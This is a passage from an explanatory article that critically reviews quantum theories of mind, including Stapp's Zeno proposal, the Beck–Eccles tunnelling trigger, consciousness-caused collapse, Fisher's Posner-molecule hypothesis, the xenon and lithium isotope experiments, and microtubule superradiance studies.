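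Donald thinks that if something other than neurons chooses, Stapp has put a little man inside the brain. Producing the Zeno effect in a laboratory requires a carefully built apparatus, and Stapp does not say what plays that part in a brain. He also does not explain why a mind that can steer atoms inside the skull cannot steer electrons in a laboratory. In *On a Model of Quantum Mechanics and the Mind*, de Barros (2014) finds Stapp's use of the Zeno effect circular as an account of how mind acts on matter, though he believes a modified version could avoid this.

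According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stapp proposed in 2015 that nature's answers are not random, but are biased by the positive or negative values in observers' minds. This gives the mind real influence, but it changes the probabilities of quantum mechanics, which he had previously promised to leave alone.

### A tunnelling trigger at the synapse

Like Stapp, Beck and Eccles looked at the release of neurotransmitter. An impulse arriving at a synapse often fails to release any. *The causal consciousness*, a 2002 paper that builds on their model, gives the probability of release as 0.16 to 0.30 per impulse. In 1992 Beck and Eccles proposed that a particle tunnelling through an energy barrier triggers the release, which would make the failures a matter of quantum chance.

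They needed a test of whether such a trigger would be quantum or thermal. The average thermal energy of motion in one direction is $kT/2$, about $10^{-2}$ electronvolts at room temperature. A process whose quantum energy exceeds this stands out from the heat. For a particle of mass $M$ confined to a site of width $\Delta q$, the energy is roughly

$$E \approx \frac{h^2}{2M(\Delta q)^2}$$

If the site is about 4 nanometres wide, $E$ reaches $10^{-2}$ electronvolts only for masses up to about ten electron masses. A vesicle, the bubble of membrane that holds the transmitter, is far too heavy, because at that energy its quantum wavelength is less than a thousandth of an atom's width. Beck and Eccles therefore attributed the quantum event to a quasi-particle, a collective movement of many atoms or electrons that behaves like one light particle. The corresponding time, $h/E$, is under $10^{-12}$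 seconds. Cellular processes take $10^{-9}$ seconds or more, so the quantum event is over before they respond, and nothing has to stay coherent afterwards. In this respect the proposal resembles hydrogen tunnelling in enzymes, and the decoherence argument does little to weaken it.

The evidence is thin, however. The model gives release probabilities between 0 and 0.7, which covers the observed range, but a thermal model with an adjustable barrier could do the same. Temperature offers a better test, because the rate at which heat carries a particle over a barrier depends steeply on temperature, while the rate of pure tunnelling doesn't depend on it. Release involves many steps, including the movement of calcium and the fusion of two membranes, so an experimenter would have to isolate the trigger to see the difference. Beck later described the trigger as an electron transfer between molecules,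 and *The causal consciousness* assigns it to beta-neurexin, a protein at the nerve ending. These candidates are more specific, but they are not measurements of tunnelling.

The model could be right about synapses without explaining anything about the mind. Eccles wanted a way for the will to act on the brain, and he and Beck suggested that an intention does this by "momentarily increasing the probability of exocytosis", the release of transmitter. They didn't justify this step. The particle's energy and the barrier determine the probability of tunnelling, so an intention would have to change one of these, as any physical cause could, or else violate quantum mechanics. Beck wrote in 2001 that science cannot answer questions about the mind.

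Scale is also a problem, because mental activity is associated with thousands of neurons working together. Hepp pointed out that independent random events at single synapses would just produce a noisy network. Beck suggested ways order might emerge from the noise, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes the problem as unsolved.

### Consciousness as the cause of collapse

The oldest proposal puts consciousness at the end of a chain of measurements. In 1932 John von Neumann showed that quantum mechanics predicts the same results whether collapse occurs at the measuring instrument or in the observer's brain. Fritz London and Edmond Bauer argued in 1939 that the observer's consciousness completes the measurement. In 1961 Wigner imagined a friend who observes an atom in a superposition. If the friend obeyed the Schrödinger equation, he would enter a superposition of having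 seen one result and having seen the other, in "suspended animation" until Wigner asked him. Wigner found this absurd and concluded that the equation fails for conscious beings.

In the 1970s, Eugene Wigner gave up the idea that consciousness causes quantum collapse, partly because it seemed to lead to solipsism, the view that only one's own mind is certain to exist, and partly because of Zeh's work on decoherence. That work undermines his "Wigner's friend" example, since no friend is isolated from the surrounding air, but it leaves the question of collapse open.

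Chalmers and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen revived the view, without endorsing it, in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*. Critics had called it vague because nobody could say exactly which things are conscious. Chalmers and McQueen answer by borrowing integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness. The theory assigns a system a number, $\Phi$, for how far its parts work as a whole, and a "Q-shape", a set of weighted points meant to capture what its experience is like. On their account, when a person looks at a particle that is in two places, the superposition spreads to the instrument, the eye and the brain. It ends when it reaches the brain states that correspond to experience, because experience resists superposition.

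The simplest version, in which experience can never be in superposition, fails because of the same Zeno effect that Stapp wanted to use. To change from one state to another, a quantum system has to pass through superpositions of the two. At the first instant the new state has almost no weight, so collapse returns the system to the old one, and the same happens at every later instant. If this were true, nobody could wake up, and consciousness could not have appeared in the universe.

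Chalmers and McQueen therefore allow superpositions of experience but make them unstable. They adapt a theory of gradual collapse by the physicist Philip Pearle, whose general form is

$$d\psi = \left[-\frac{i}{\hbar}H\,dt + \sqrt{\lambda}\,(A-\langle A\rangle)\,dW - \frac{\lambda}{2}(A-\langle A\rangle)^2\,dt\right]\psi$$

The first term is the ordinary Schrödinger equation. $A$ is the quantity whose superpositions collapse, $\langle A\rangle$ is its average, $dW$ is a random nudge and $\lambda$ sets the speed of collapse. If $A$ has a definite value, the extra terms vanish. Otherwise the alternatives behave like two gamblers who start with 60 and 40 dollars and bet a dollar at a time on coin flips until one is broke. The gambler who starts with 60 dollars wins 60 per cent of the time, and similarly each alternative becomes the outcome with its quantum probability.

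Chalmers and McQueen use the Q-shape for $A$. Okon and Sebastián's *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018) builds on the same approach but uses $\Phi$. Chalmers and McQueen object that a person looking at a screen in a superposition of blue and green might have the same $\Phi$ whether seeing blue or green, in which case the person would never see one colour.

If the speed $\lambda$ is too large, minds freeze again, and if it is too small, people spend long periods in superposed experiences. Some superposition remains at any speed, which is awkward because Wigner's reason for proposing the theory was that he found superposed experience absurd. Chalmers and McQueen suggest that such superpositions might be an unfamiliar kind of experience that nobody can notice or report, and they count this as a significant drawback.

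### What would refute it

The thermal-noise objection doesn't refute this view, because the view holds that consciousness selects among alternatives that have already decohered. It would count against the view if a system that the theory classes as conscious showed interference between two different experiences, because consciousness would not have collapsed them.

Such tests are feasible for simple systems. In 2019 experimenters observed interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms, which is strong evidence against any version in which things that small are conscious and collapse quickly. Integrated information theory assigns some consciousness even to two connected units that keep swapping their states, and a quantum computer could put such a pair into a superposition of two Q-shapes. A 2016 experiment with a quantum gate that swaps two units came close to this test, but the gate had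 no feedback between the units, so its $\Phi$ was probably zero. Chalmers and McQueen expect that a successful test would rule out the combination of standard integrated information theory and fast collapse. A defender could then raise the threshold for consciousness, slow the collapse or choose another theory of consciousness, so the general idea is much harder to refute than any one version.

Running the test on people would require isolating a brain from its surroundings, because decoherence would otherwise hide the interference whether or not consciousness causes collapse. The brain's warmth and wetness, the main evidence against Orch OR, therefore also hinder the most direct test of this theory.

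### Chance without experience

If consciousness collapses quantum states with the standard probabilities, its influence on behaviour is random. Chalmers and McQueen accept that a being whose brain states caused the collapse without any experience would behave just as a conscious one does. They mention a version in which conscious choices favour intelligent outcomes, but don't find it attractive. Experiments could in principle detect that bias in the probabilities.

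Without such a bias, quantum events contribute only chance, though there may be a good deal of it. Georgiev estimates that at any second thousands of neurons in the human cortex are so close to firing that a single ion channel can determine whether each one fires. Such an event could determine Tegmark's snap decision between a smile and a frown. But chance does little to explain deliberate action, since a choice that comes from a random event is no more the person's own than one that comes from a fixed cause. It doesn't help to explain experience either. Replacing a simulated brain's random number generator with a quantum device would give no new reason to think that the simulation feels anything.

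## Could nuclear spins in the brain escape the noise?

Nuclear spins in the brain could probably stay coherent for seconds, because they interact weakly with their surroundings. It is much less clear whether they affect neurons. Something would have to entangle them, protect them from noise and turn their state into a chemical signal. In *Quantum Cognition*, Fisher (2015) proposed how all this might happen by listing what a quantum processor in the brain would need, then searching biochemistry for parts that might supply it. He estimated that the spins could stay coherent for a day, but later calculations put this at seconds or less. Some animal experiments suggest that an atom's nuclear spin can change how a drug acts, though they don't favour Fisher's mechanism over others.

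### Why phosphorus?

A nucleus with spin behaves like a tiny magnet. If its spin is greater than 1/2, its electric charge is also slightly uneven, so the electric fields of nearby electrons and ions disturb it. A spin-1/2 nucleus responds only to magnetic fields, which disturb it much less. In water, a lithium-7 nucleus (spin 3/2) stays coherent for about 10 seconds, while lithium-6 (spin 1) can last as long as five minutes because its charge is nearly even.

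Among the common elements and ions of living cells, only hydrogen and phosphorus have spin-1/2 nuclei. Hydrogen in brain tissue loses its coherence in about a tenth of a second, so Fisher chose phosphorus. Cells contain it as phosphate, a phosphorus atom surrounded by four oxygens, whose nuclei ordinarily have no spin. In body fluids, however, a hydrogen ion usually attaches to the phosphate, and its spin disrupts the phosphorus's coherence within about a second. A phosphate can drift the width of a cell in a hundredth of a second, so it could carry a quantum state across the cell but not store one.

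### From an enzyme to two neurons

Fisher's source of entanglement is pyrophosphate, a pair of joined phosphates that cells produce when they break down their fuel, ATP. The two phosphorus spins can be in a singlet state, which is entangled,

$$|s\rangle = \frac{|\!\uparrow\downarrow\rangle - |\!\downarrow\uparrow\rangle}{\sqrt2}$$

or in one of three triplet states. An enzyme called pyrophosphatase splits the pair. Fisher supposes that the ion must first make a quarter turn inside the enzyme, to a position where magnesium ions weaken its central bond. It can turn clockwise or anticlockwise, and the two routes end half a turn apart, which amounts to swapping the two phosphorus nuclei. Because the nuclei are identical, quantum mechanics makes the two routes reinforce each other for a singlet and oppose each other for a triplet:

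$$t_{\text{singlet}} = t_{\text{clockwise}} + t_{\text{anticlockwise}}, \qquad t_{\text{triplet}} = t_{\text{clockwise}} - t_{\text{anticlockwise}}$$

Here each $t$ is a rate of turning. If turning is equally easy in both directions, a triplet cannot turn, so only singlets split. The two phosphates then drift apart with their spins entangled.

1. In the fluid between cells, the phosphates join calcium to form Posner molecules, clusters of nine calcium ions and six phosphates just under a nanometre wide. Calcium displaces the troublesome hydrogen, and nearly all calcium nuclei have no spin. Two Posner molecules are entangled if each contains one phosphate from the same pyrophosphate.
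2. After a nerve ending releases the neurotransmitter glutamate, it takes back the empty vesicles, which may swallow Posner molecules with the surrounding fluid. The vesicles turn acidic and dissolve the molecules. A protein called VGLUT, which normally loads glutamate, then moves the phosphates into the cell, where they form Posner molecules again.
3. Two Posner molecules inside the cell may bind. Water can then break them up, which releases 18 calcium ions. The calcium triggers more glutamate release and makes the next neuron likelier to fire.

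VGLUT resembles a phosphate transporter from the kidney, and frog eggs took up phosphate when researchers gave them VGLUT. The second step still has a weak point, because the phosphates are briefly free again and stay coherent for only about a second. The third step needs many molecules, because a nerve ending of one cubic micrometre already holds about 60 free calcium ions at rest, and a nerve impulse lets in thousands more.

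The link between neurons comes from a rule about binding. Each Posner molecule has a "pseudospin" $\sigma$ of −1, 0 or 1, which describes how its six spins behave when the molecule makes a third of a turn. Two molecules can bind only if their pseudospins add up to zero. Let $a$ and $a'$ be one entangled pair and $b$ and $b'$ another, with $a$ and $b$ in one neuron and $a'$ and $b'$ in a second. If the pseudospins in each pair are always opposite and all three values are equally likely, $a$ and $b$ can bind one time in three. Whenever they can, $a'$ and $b'$ can too, because their pseudospins also add up to zero. The molecules therefore release calcium in both neurons a third of the time, compared with a ninth for unrelated molecules. *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* (2017) describes the same effect, in which one binding raises the probability of another elsewhere.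 The binding acts as a measurement and ends the entanglement, but the two neurons have already received their correlated signals.

However, these odds depend only on how often each combination of pseudospins occurs. Unentangled pairs with opposite pseudospins would also give exactly one third. Fisher suggests dividing a solution of Posner molecules between two containers and looking for calcium release that coincides in both. Coinciding release would show that the molecules were correlated, but not that they were entangled. *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026) therefore asks for correlations that no classical mixture could produce.

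### From a day to less than a second

Fisher's estimate of one day comes from a random walk. Hydrogen nuclei in the surrounding water disturb a phosphorus spin at a rate of about $10^3$ per second, which would scramble it in a millisecond if the Posner molecule stood still. But the molecule tumbles about $10^{11}$ times a second, so each disturbance lasts only $10^{-11}$ seconds and shifts the spin by about $10^{-8}$ before its direction changes. Random shifts add up as the square root of their number, so it takes about $10^{16}$ of them to scramble the spin:

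$$t \approx \frac{f_{\text{tumble}}}{f_{\text{disturb}}^2} = \frac{10^{11}}{(10^3)^2} = 10^5\ \text{seconds}$$

In *Posner molecules*, Swift, Fisher and Van de Walle (2017) calculated the molecule's structure, called it an ideal environment for long coherence, and raised the estimated coherence time to about 21 days.

Player and Hore (2018), in *Posner qubits*, found that both figures left out the effect of the molecule's own nuclei. Its six phosphorus nuclei sit about half a nanometre apart, and each disturbs its neighbours about as strongly as Fisher assumed the water would. Each of the two entangled nuclei has five such neighbours. The molecule also takes about 58 trillionths of a second to turn, roughly six times as long as Fisher assumed. A rough estimate with these numbers gives 19 minutes, and the full calculation gives 37.

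Player and Hore call 37 minutes a strict upper limit, because they assumed a rigid molecule in pure water. A thicker fluid or a brief attachment to a protein would slow the molecule's tumbling and shorten that time. Dissolved oxygen is magnetic and would disturb the spins. A Posner molecule might also swap one of its phosphates for one from the surrounding fluid, which would replace an entangled spin with a random one. Player and Hore therefore consider a few seconds more likely than half an hour. Chemists have kept two carbon nuclei in a singlet state for over an hour at room temperature, but both were in one specially designed molecule. Nuclei in separate molecules can't have the same protection, because the molecules tumble independently.

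Even without noise, the entanglement would not stay in the pair of spins that the enzyme entangled, because the spins in each molecule act on one another. In Player and Hore's simulation, the probability of finding that pair in the singlet state fell within a second to 25 per cent, the same as for two random spins, and only occasionally rose above the 50 per cent that entanglement of the pair requires. The entanglement might survive in a form that involves more of the twelve spins, but it would have to be able to affect the binding of two molecules.

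*The Biological Qubit* (2022) weakened the proposal further. Its simulations treated the Posner molecule as a cluster that keeps changing between irregular shapes, and the entanglement between two such molecules disappeared in less than a second. Entanglement between dimers, which are smaller clusters with four phosphorus nuclei, lasted hundreds of seconds. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (2025) explains that the nuclei of a Posner molecule disturb one another too much. Dimers might therefore replace Posner molecules for storing entanglement, but not in the rest of the mechanism. Fisher's binding rule depends on the pseudospin, which exists only if the molecule has threefold symmetry, so the rule doesn't apply to irregular clusters or, without a new argument, to dimers.

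| Source | How long entanglement or coherence lasts |
|---|---|
| Fisher | About a day |
| Swift and colleagues | About 21 days |
| Player and Hore | At most 37 minutes, probably a few seconds |
| *The Biological Qubit*, irregular Posner molecules | Less than a second |
| *The Biological Qubit*, dimers | Hundreds of seconds |

The enzyme's proposed role is also in doubt. According to *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum*, realistic models of the spins suggest that splitting pyrophosphate is an inefficient way to entangle them.

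Experimenters have found evidence of Posner molecules in simulated body fluids. Mitochondria store calcium as a gel of calcium phosphate, and most researchers believe that Posner clusters are its building blocks. Neither finding shows that free Posner molecules pass between neurons. *Limits of the quantum cognition hypothesis* (2022) reports laboratory measurements of singlet lifetimes in pyrophosphate. In Fisher's mechanism, pyrophosphate is the starting material, and Posner molecules store the quantum information. Ma and Wang found no direct observation of entanglement between nuclei in identified Posner molecules, either in a test tube or in tissue.

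### Xenon with and without spin

Isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons, allow an indirect test. They have almost the same chemistry but can differ in nuclear spin. If swapping one isotope for another changes an animal's behaviour, spin may be the reason.

The best-known experiment uses xenon, a gas that acts as an anaesthetic. Li and colleagues, in *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (2018), divided 80 male mice into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different isotope. They measured loss of the righting reflex. A mouse turned onto its back normally rolls over at once, and one that doesn't within 10 seconds counts as anaesthetised. The ED50 is the concentration at which half the mice fail to roll over. Because xenon is a weak anaesthetic, every mouse also breathed 0.5 per cent isoflurane, a stronger one.

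| Isotope | Nuclear spin | ED50 with isoflurane | Calculated ED50 for xenon alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15 ± 4% | 70 ± 4% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16 ± 5% | 72 ± 5% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22 ± 5% | 99 ± 5% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23 ± 7% | 105 ± 7% |

The isotopes with spin were weaker anaesthetics, so the mice needed more of them. Mass can't explain the difference, because xenon-131 and xenon-132 differ by less than one per cent in mass but by about 40 per cent in calculated dose. All four isotopes are also equally polarisable, meaning their electrons shift equally easily in an electric field. Polarisability affects how xenon binds to proteins.

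The last column looks more precise than it should. Nobody can breathe 105 per cent xenon at normal pressure, so its values must be calculated from the mixtures. They are about 4.6 times the measured ones, yet the uncertainties are the same in both columns. If the uncertainties are scaled in proportion, 70 ± 4 becomes about 70 ± 19 and 99 ± 5 becomes about 99 ± 22. The values also imply that isoflurane supplied nearly four fifths of the anaesthetic effect. A group of mice about 15 per cent less sensitive to isoflurane would have produced the same gap with no effect of spin. It would be a coincidence if both groups given xenon with nuclear spin differed in this way and neither of the other groups did, but the result needs repeating. Wang and Ozturk (2026), in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, think the signal looks robust, but acknowledge that every interpretation,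 including their own, depends on others reproducing it.

### Lithium and calcium

Fisher's second suggested test involves lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder. Lithium might replace the central calcium of a Posner molecule and disturb its phosphorus spins. If so, lithium-6 and lithium-7 should affect behaviour differently. Researchers had already reported in 1986 that mother rats given lithium-6 were unusually alert and those given lithium-7 unusually sluggish.

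Delacour, Deline and colleagues (2025), in *Isotope-specific lithium bioactivity*, review the evidence since then. In a 2020 experiment co-authored by Fisher, rats ate food containing lithium and then received ketamine, which makes them hyperactive. Lithium-6 reduced the hyperactivity more strongly and for longer than lithium-7, although blood levels were similar. Lithium-6 is also more poisonous to mice, with a lethal dose of 13.2 milliequivalents per kilogram, against 15.9 for lithium-7. Natural lithium is 92.5 per cent lithium-7, so its lethal dose should be about 15.7, but it was measured at 14.9. Measurement error may therefore account for part of the difference between the isotopes.

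Lithium is a less clean test of spin than xenon because lithium-7 is a sixth heavier than lithium-6. One older study found about 1.5 times as much lithium-6 as lithium-7 in the rat cortex, which could explain a stronger effect from lithium-6 without any role for spin. More recent measurements on mitochondria, isolated nerve endings and cultured neurons found no difference in uptake. The two isotopes act alike on the enzymes that researchers usually suspect of causing lithium's effects. *Effects of natural Lithium and Lithium isotopes on voltage gated sodium channel* found only very small differences in how they act on sodium channels, and only in one of two kinds of neuron.

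Calcium storage in mitochondria is the exception. Lithium changes how much calcium brain mitochondria can hold, and lithium-7 has a larger effect than lithium-6. *Lithium isotopes differentially modify mitochondrial amorphous calcium phosphate cluster size distribution* shows that both isotopes enter calcium phosphate as it forms. This is the closest the evidence comes to Fisher's clusters, but it doesn't involve entanglement, and the difference between the isotopes could be due to their mass. The results in rats also conflict with the simplest reading of Fisher's idea. Lithium-7 has the larger magnetic moment, so it should disturb the phosphorus spins more and calm the animals more, yet lithium-6 worked better. *Giant and Opposite Lithium Isotope Effects on Rat Hippocampus Synaptic Activity*, a 2025 preprint, reports that the isotopes have large and opposite effects on synapses in rat brain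 tissue. If other laboratories confirm this, it would connect the effects on mitochondria to those on behaviour.

Swapping calcium isotopes is the most direct test of Posner molecules. Calcium-40 has no spin, but calcium-43 has spin 7/2 and should disturb the phosphorus nuclei beside it. A cluster has nine calcium ions, so if a tenth of the available calcium were calcium-43, about 60 per cent of new clusters would contain at least one. Ma and Wang describe an experiment, published in 2020, in which R. Chen and colleagues injected a calcium-binding chemical into the fluid-filled spaces of mouse brains, which changed the animals' response to an anaesthetic. Calcium-40 and calcium-43 both reversed the change, with no significant difference between them. The result counts against the idea that long-lived entanglement in Posner molecules keeps mice awake. The experiment would not have detected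 a small effect, or one on some other brain function.

### Four explanations

Posner molecules are a poor explanation for the xenon result. Xenon is chemically inert and isn't part of the molecule, so its nuclei would have to disturb the phosphorus nuclei from outside, where the hydrogen nuclei of water outnumber them by more than ten thousand to one. If xenon nuclei did disturb the phosphorus, and consciousness depended on the phosphorus entanglement, xenon with spin should be the stronger anaesthetic, but in the experiment it was the weaker one. Li and colleagues suggest that xenon with spin takes part in conscious processing and so partly counteracts its own anaesthetic effect, but they don't give a mechanism.

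Radical pairs offer a more definite way for nuclear spins to affect the brain. These are pairs of molecules with unpaired electrons, like those in the leading account of the bird compass. In *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* (2021), Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues start from evidence that xenon blocks the NMDA receptor, a protein through which glutamate excites neurons. They propose that a reactive form of oxygen takes an electron from a tryptophan in the receptor. The two unpaired electrons begin in a singlet state and oscillate between singlet and triplet. A xenon nucleus with spin changes this oscillation, and therefore the proportion of pairs that recombine as singlets. *Magnetic field effects in biology* reports that chemists have known since 1976 that nuclear spin can alter reactions in this way.

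With suitable parameter values, the model reproduces the potencies of xenon-131 and xenon-129, which are 0.71 and 0.67 of xenon-132's. But it assumes that potency is proportional to the singlet yield, and no known process in the receptor makes it so. The fit is also easy to get. Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and Simon (2020), in *Could radical pairs play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia?*, matched the same data with a different amino acid, a much weaker coupling to xenon and pairs that lasted a microsecond instead of about 18 billionths of a second. Experimenters could test this earlier version's prediction that a magnetic field should alter the potency of xenon with spin but not of spinless xenon.

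Wang and Ozturk identify a serious gap in the evidence. Light creates the radical pairs in birds, but nobody has shown that such pairs form where anaesthetics act. They also object that heat would destroy large-scale entanglement long before it could affect a chemical signal. This does not apply to the model, which needs only two electrons to stay entangled for less than a microsecond.

Their own explanation needs no entanglement at all. Proteins and membranes are chiral, meaning that their molecules have a handedness like that of a glove, and electrons with one spin direction pass through such molecules more easily than electrons with the other. Wang and Ozturk propose that a xenon nucleus, through its coupling to electrons, inherits some of this preference. In their model, one spin orientation enters the site of action $\alpha$ times faster and leaves $\alpha$ times more slowly, and the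 other does the reverse, with

$$\alpha = e^{\Delta E/2kT} \approx 2.55 \quad \text{for } \Delta E = 0.05 \text{ electronvolts}$$

Nuclei that enter in the favoured orientation flip inside and then leave quickly, so less xenon with spin accumulates. The dose needed therefore rises by about 50 per cent.

The model takes $\Delta E$ from measurements on electrons, but 0.05 electronvolts is more than 100,000 times the coupling between a xenon nucleus and an electron that Smith and colleagues calculated, and the effect vanishes if $\Delta E$ is below about 0.02 electronvolts. The model's treatment of spin flipping is also suspect. An orientation that enters easily and leaves slowly must have a lower energy inside, so at equilibrium most nuclei should be in that orientation, and more xenon with spin should accumulate. The model gets the opposite result by letting the two orientations even out inside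 as if their energies were equal, which would require a constant supply of energy. Still, the basic idea is easy to test without animals. Wang and Ozturk suggest comparing how strongly each isotope blocks the NMDA receptor and how much of each dissolves in oil, with vesicles made of molecules that lack handedness as a control.

Ordinary pharmacology could still explain the results for both drugs. The lithium results could come from differences in mass or uptake, and the xenon result from differences between the groups of mice. Ma and Wang conclude that the isotope data do not favour Posner molecules over radical pairs or conventional explanations.

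### From a spin effect to experience

If other laboratories confirm the xenon result, it would show that nuclear spin affects how much xenon it takes to stop a mouse from rolling back onto its feet. This righting reflex is a convenient substitute for consciousness because many anaesthetics abolish it at about the doses that make people unconscious. But the reflex also needs working muscles and a sense of balance, so a drug that paralysed a fully conscious mouse would abolish it too.

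Even if the reflex were a perfect measure of consciousness, anything that changes how much xenon reaches a receptor, or how tightly it binds there, would change the dose needed. Spin could do this at a single protein, and the rest of the brain could respond to the blocked receptors entirely classically. In their 2020 paper, Smith and colleagues go further and suggest that radical pairs might help create large-scale entanglement on which consciousness depends, which they call "admittedly highly speculative". Their model contains two electrons in one receptor and includes no link to electrons in other receptors.

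## What have experiments on microtubules, anaesthetics and brain scans found?

Experimenters have reported that light energy spreads further through microtubules than a standard calculation predicts, that rats given a microtubule drug take longer to lose consciousness under anaesthesia, and that an unusual MRI signal in the human brain is synchronised with the heartbeat. These results bear on three different claims, although supporters of quantum theories often present them as one body of evidence. The claims are that microtubules show quantum optical effects, that they play a part in anaesthesia, and that experience depends on the quantum effects. The evidence for the first two is suggestive but open to ordinary explanations, and no experiment has yet tested the third.

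### How far energy travels in a microtubule

The eight tryptophans in each tubulin dimer glow for a few nanoseconds after absorbing ultraviolet light. In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra, Benny and colleagues, including Hameroff and Penrose, used this glow to measure how far the energy travels. They attached a dye to some of the tubulin, which came from pigs' brains. The dye takes energy from excited tryptophans, which shortens their glow. If energy can pass from one amino acid to the next, it can reach dye molecules further away, so the same amount of dye shortens the glow more.

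Kalra and colleagues calculated that the energy spreads over about 6.6 nanometres in a microtubule and about 4 nanometres in loose tubulin. For a random walk over a surface, the distance $L$ depends on the diffusion coefficient $D$ and the time $\tau$ as

$$L = \sqrt{4D\tau}$$

The reported diffusion coefficient, $D = 3.15\times10^{-9}$ square metres per second, implies that the energy diffused for about 3.5 nanoseconds across roughly the width of one tubulin dimer.

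Kalra and colleagues also simulated 3,000 such walks, using the standard theory of energy hopping between molecules, and got only 1.5 nanometres. Ma and Wang think quantum-coherent motion is the more natural explanation for the difference, but Kalra and colleagues describe the motion as "hopping". They point out that the standard theory treats each amino acid as a point, which fails when two almost touch, and that overlapping electron clouds could strengthen the coupling. They also consider their method reliable only to an order of magnitude. The experiment measured where the energy went but did not test whether it was ever in a superposition of two places. *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* lists structured classical hopping as a possible explanation for some of the long-range trends.

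Anaesthetics shortened the distance that energy travelled through microtubules, to 5.6 nanometres with etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. This fits Orch OR, which holds that anaesthetics abolish consciousness by disrupting quantum effects in microtubules. But picrotoxin, a drug that causes convulsions, also reduced the transfer of energy to the dye. Kalra and colleagues suspect that the anaesthetics simply change how strongly the protein weakens electric forces between its amino acids. They expect many other molecules that bind to tubulin to have an effect.

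The size of the reduction is also a problem for Orch OR, which predicts that a more potent anaesthetic should dampen the quantum effects more. Etomidate causes unconsciousness at roughly a hundredth of the concentration that isoflurane requires, yet the two drugs had nearly the same effect when both were tested at 50 micromoles per litre. According to Ma and Wang, researchers have shown the predicted link between potency and dampening only in computer models.

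### Tryptophans that glow together

In superradiance, a group of molecules emits light faster than any one of them could alone. Suppose that $N$ identical molecules, packed much closer together than a wavelength of light, share one excitation in phase:

$$|\psi\rangle = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\left(|1\rangle+|2\rangle+\dots+|N\rangle\right)$$

Here $|j\rangle$ means that molecule $j$ is excited. Each molecule contributes an amplitude of $1/\sqrt N$ to the light, and the contributions add up to $\sqrt N$. The emission rate is proportional to the square of this sum, so it is $N$ times the rate of a single molecule. If the phases make the contributions cancel, the group hardly emits.

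Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, calculated that large assemblies of microtubules should have superradiant states, in which many tryptophans together emit light faster than one would alone. In a centriole, a barrel of 27 microtubules that helps organise cell division, the brightest state should emit about 4,000 times as fast as one tryptophan. Random variations in the tryptophans' energies, of the size expected from heat, reduce this to about 20 times.

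Babcock and colleagues measured the quantum yield, the fraction of absorbed photons that the sample re-emits, rather than the speed of emission. The table gives the yield from tryptophan at two wavelengths of incoming light. Other amino acids also absorb at 280 nanometres, but at 295 nanometres practically only tryptophan does.

| Sample | Yield at 280 nanometres | Yield at 295 nanometres |
|---|---|---|
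| Free tryptophan | 12.4 ± 1.1% | 11.4 ± 1.1% |
| Tubulin dimers | 10.6 ± 0.6% | 10.9 ± 1.3% |
| Microtubules | 17.6 ± 2.1% | 14.7 ± 1.6% |

Assembling tubulin into microtubules therefore raised the yield by about two thirds at one wavelength and one third at the other. Superradiance would raise it, because a molecule that emits faster has less time to lose its energy as heat. If $\Gamma$ is the rate of emission and $\Gamma_{\text{nr}}$ the rate of loss by other routes, the yield is

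$$\text{QY} = \frac{\Gamma}{\Gamma+\Gamma_{\text{nr}}}$$

But the yield would also rise if the other losses fell. For it to rise from 10.6 to 17.6 per cent, either emission would have to become 1.8 times as fast or the other losses would have to fall by about 45 per cent. The glow would become about 8 per cent shorter in the first case and about two thirds longer in the second, so measuring its duration would show which had happened. Babcock and colleagues did not measure it, because the measurement would have to cover times from femtoseconds to nanoseconds and the glow does not fade in a simple way. They argue that reduced losses are unlikely, because tubulin dimers had a lower yield than free tryptophan, which suggests that the protein adds losses.

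Gassab and Craddock (2026), in *Engineering quantum optical responses of microtubules through tryptophan-network simulations and ultraviolet spectroscopy*, used the same kind of model and found that superradiance should raise the yield by only about 5 per cent. Most of the increase that Babcock and colleagues measured must then have another cause, such as a change in the tryptophans' immediate surroundings or an error in estimating how much light the sample absorbed.

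Absorption is difficult to measure because microtubules scatter light, and an instrument may count scattered light as absorbed. Babcock and colleagues estimated the scattering from measurements at longer wavelengths and averaged the corrected and uncorrected results. Gassab and Craddock repeated the comparison and reported the two results separately. At 280 nanometres, the yield rose by 6 per cent without the correction and 47 per cent with it. At 295 nanometres, which gives the most direct test of the tryptophan model, it fell by 59 per cent without the correction and rose by 13 per cent with it. They therefore confirmed that the yield rises at 280 nanometres but could not determine whether it rises or falls at 295.

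Superradiance, a collective emission of light, can occur in warm water. *How Superradiance Survives Molecular Noise inside Virus Capsids* (2026) describes it at room temperature in the protein shells of a plant virus, which the experimenters had packed with dye and suspended in water. According to *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025), researchers have also linked superradiance to bundles of actin, amyloid fibrils and the proteins that harvest light in photosynthesis. Superradiance could therefore occur in microtubules without having anything to do with the brain.

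### Nanoseconds of ultraviolet

In the optical experiments, ultraviolet light creates brief excited states that differ in both duration and kind from the states Orch OR needs.

| State | Duration |
|---|---|
| Brightest collective state in an ideal centriole (calculated) | about 0.5 picoseconds |
| Excitation wandering through a microtubule | about 3.5 nanoseconds |
| Orch OR, fast version | 100 nanoseconds |
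| Orch OR, slow version | 25 milliseconds |

The excitation measured by Kalra and colleagues lasts about a thirtieth as long as the fast version of Orch OR requires, and a seven-millionth as long as the slow version requires. Its coherence may be even shorter, because molecules can stay excited after they lose coherence. Highlighter ink, for example, glows for nanoseconds after absorbing light, but physicists don't infer from this that its molecules stay in superposition for that long.

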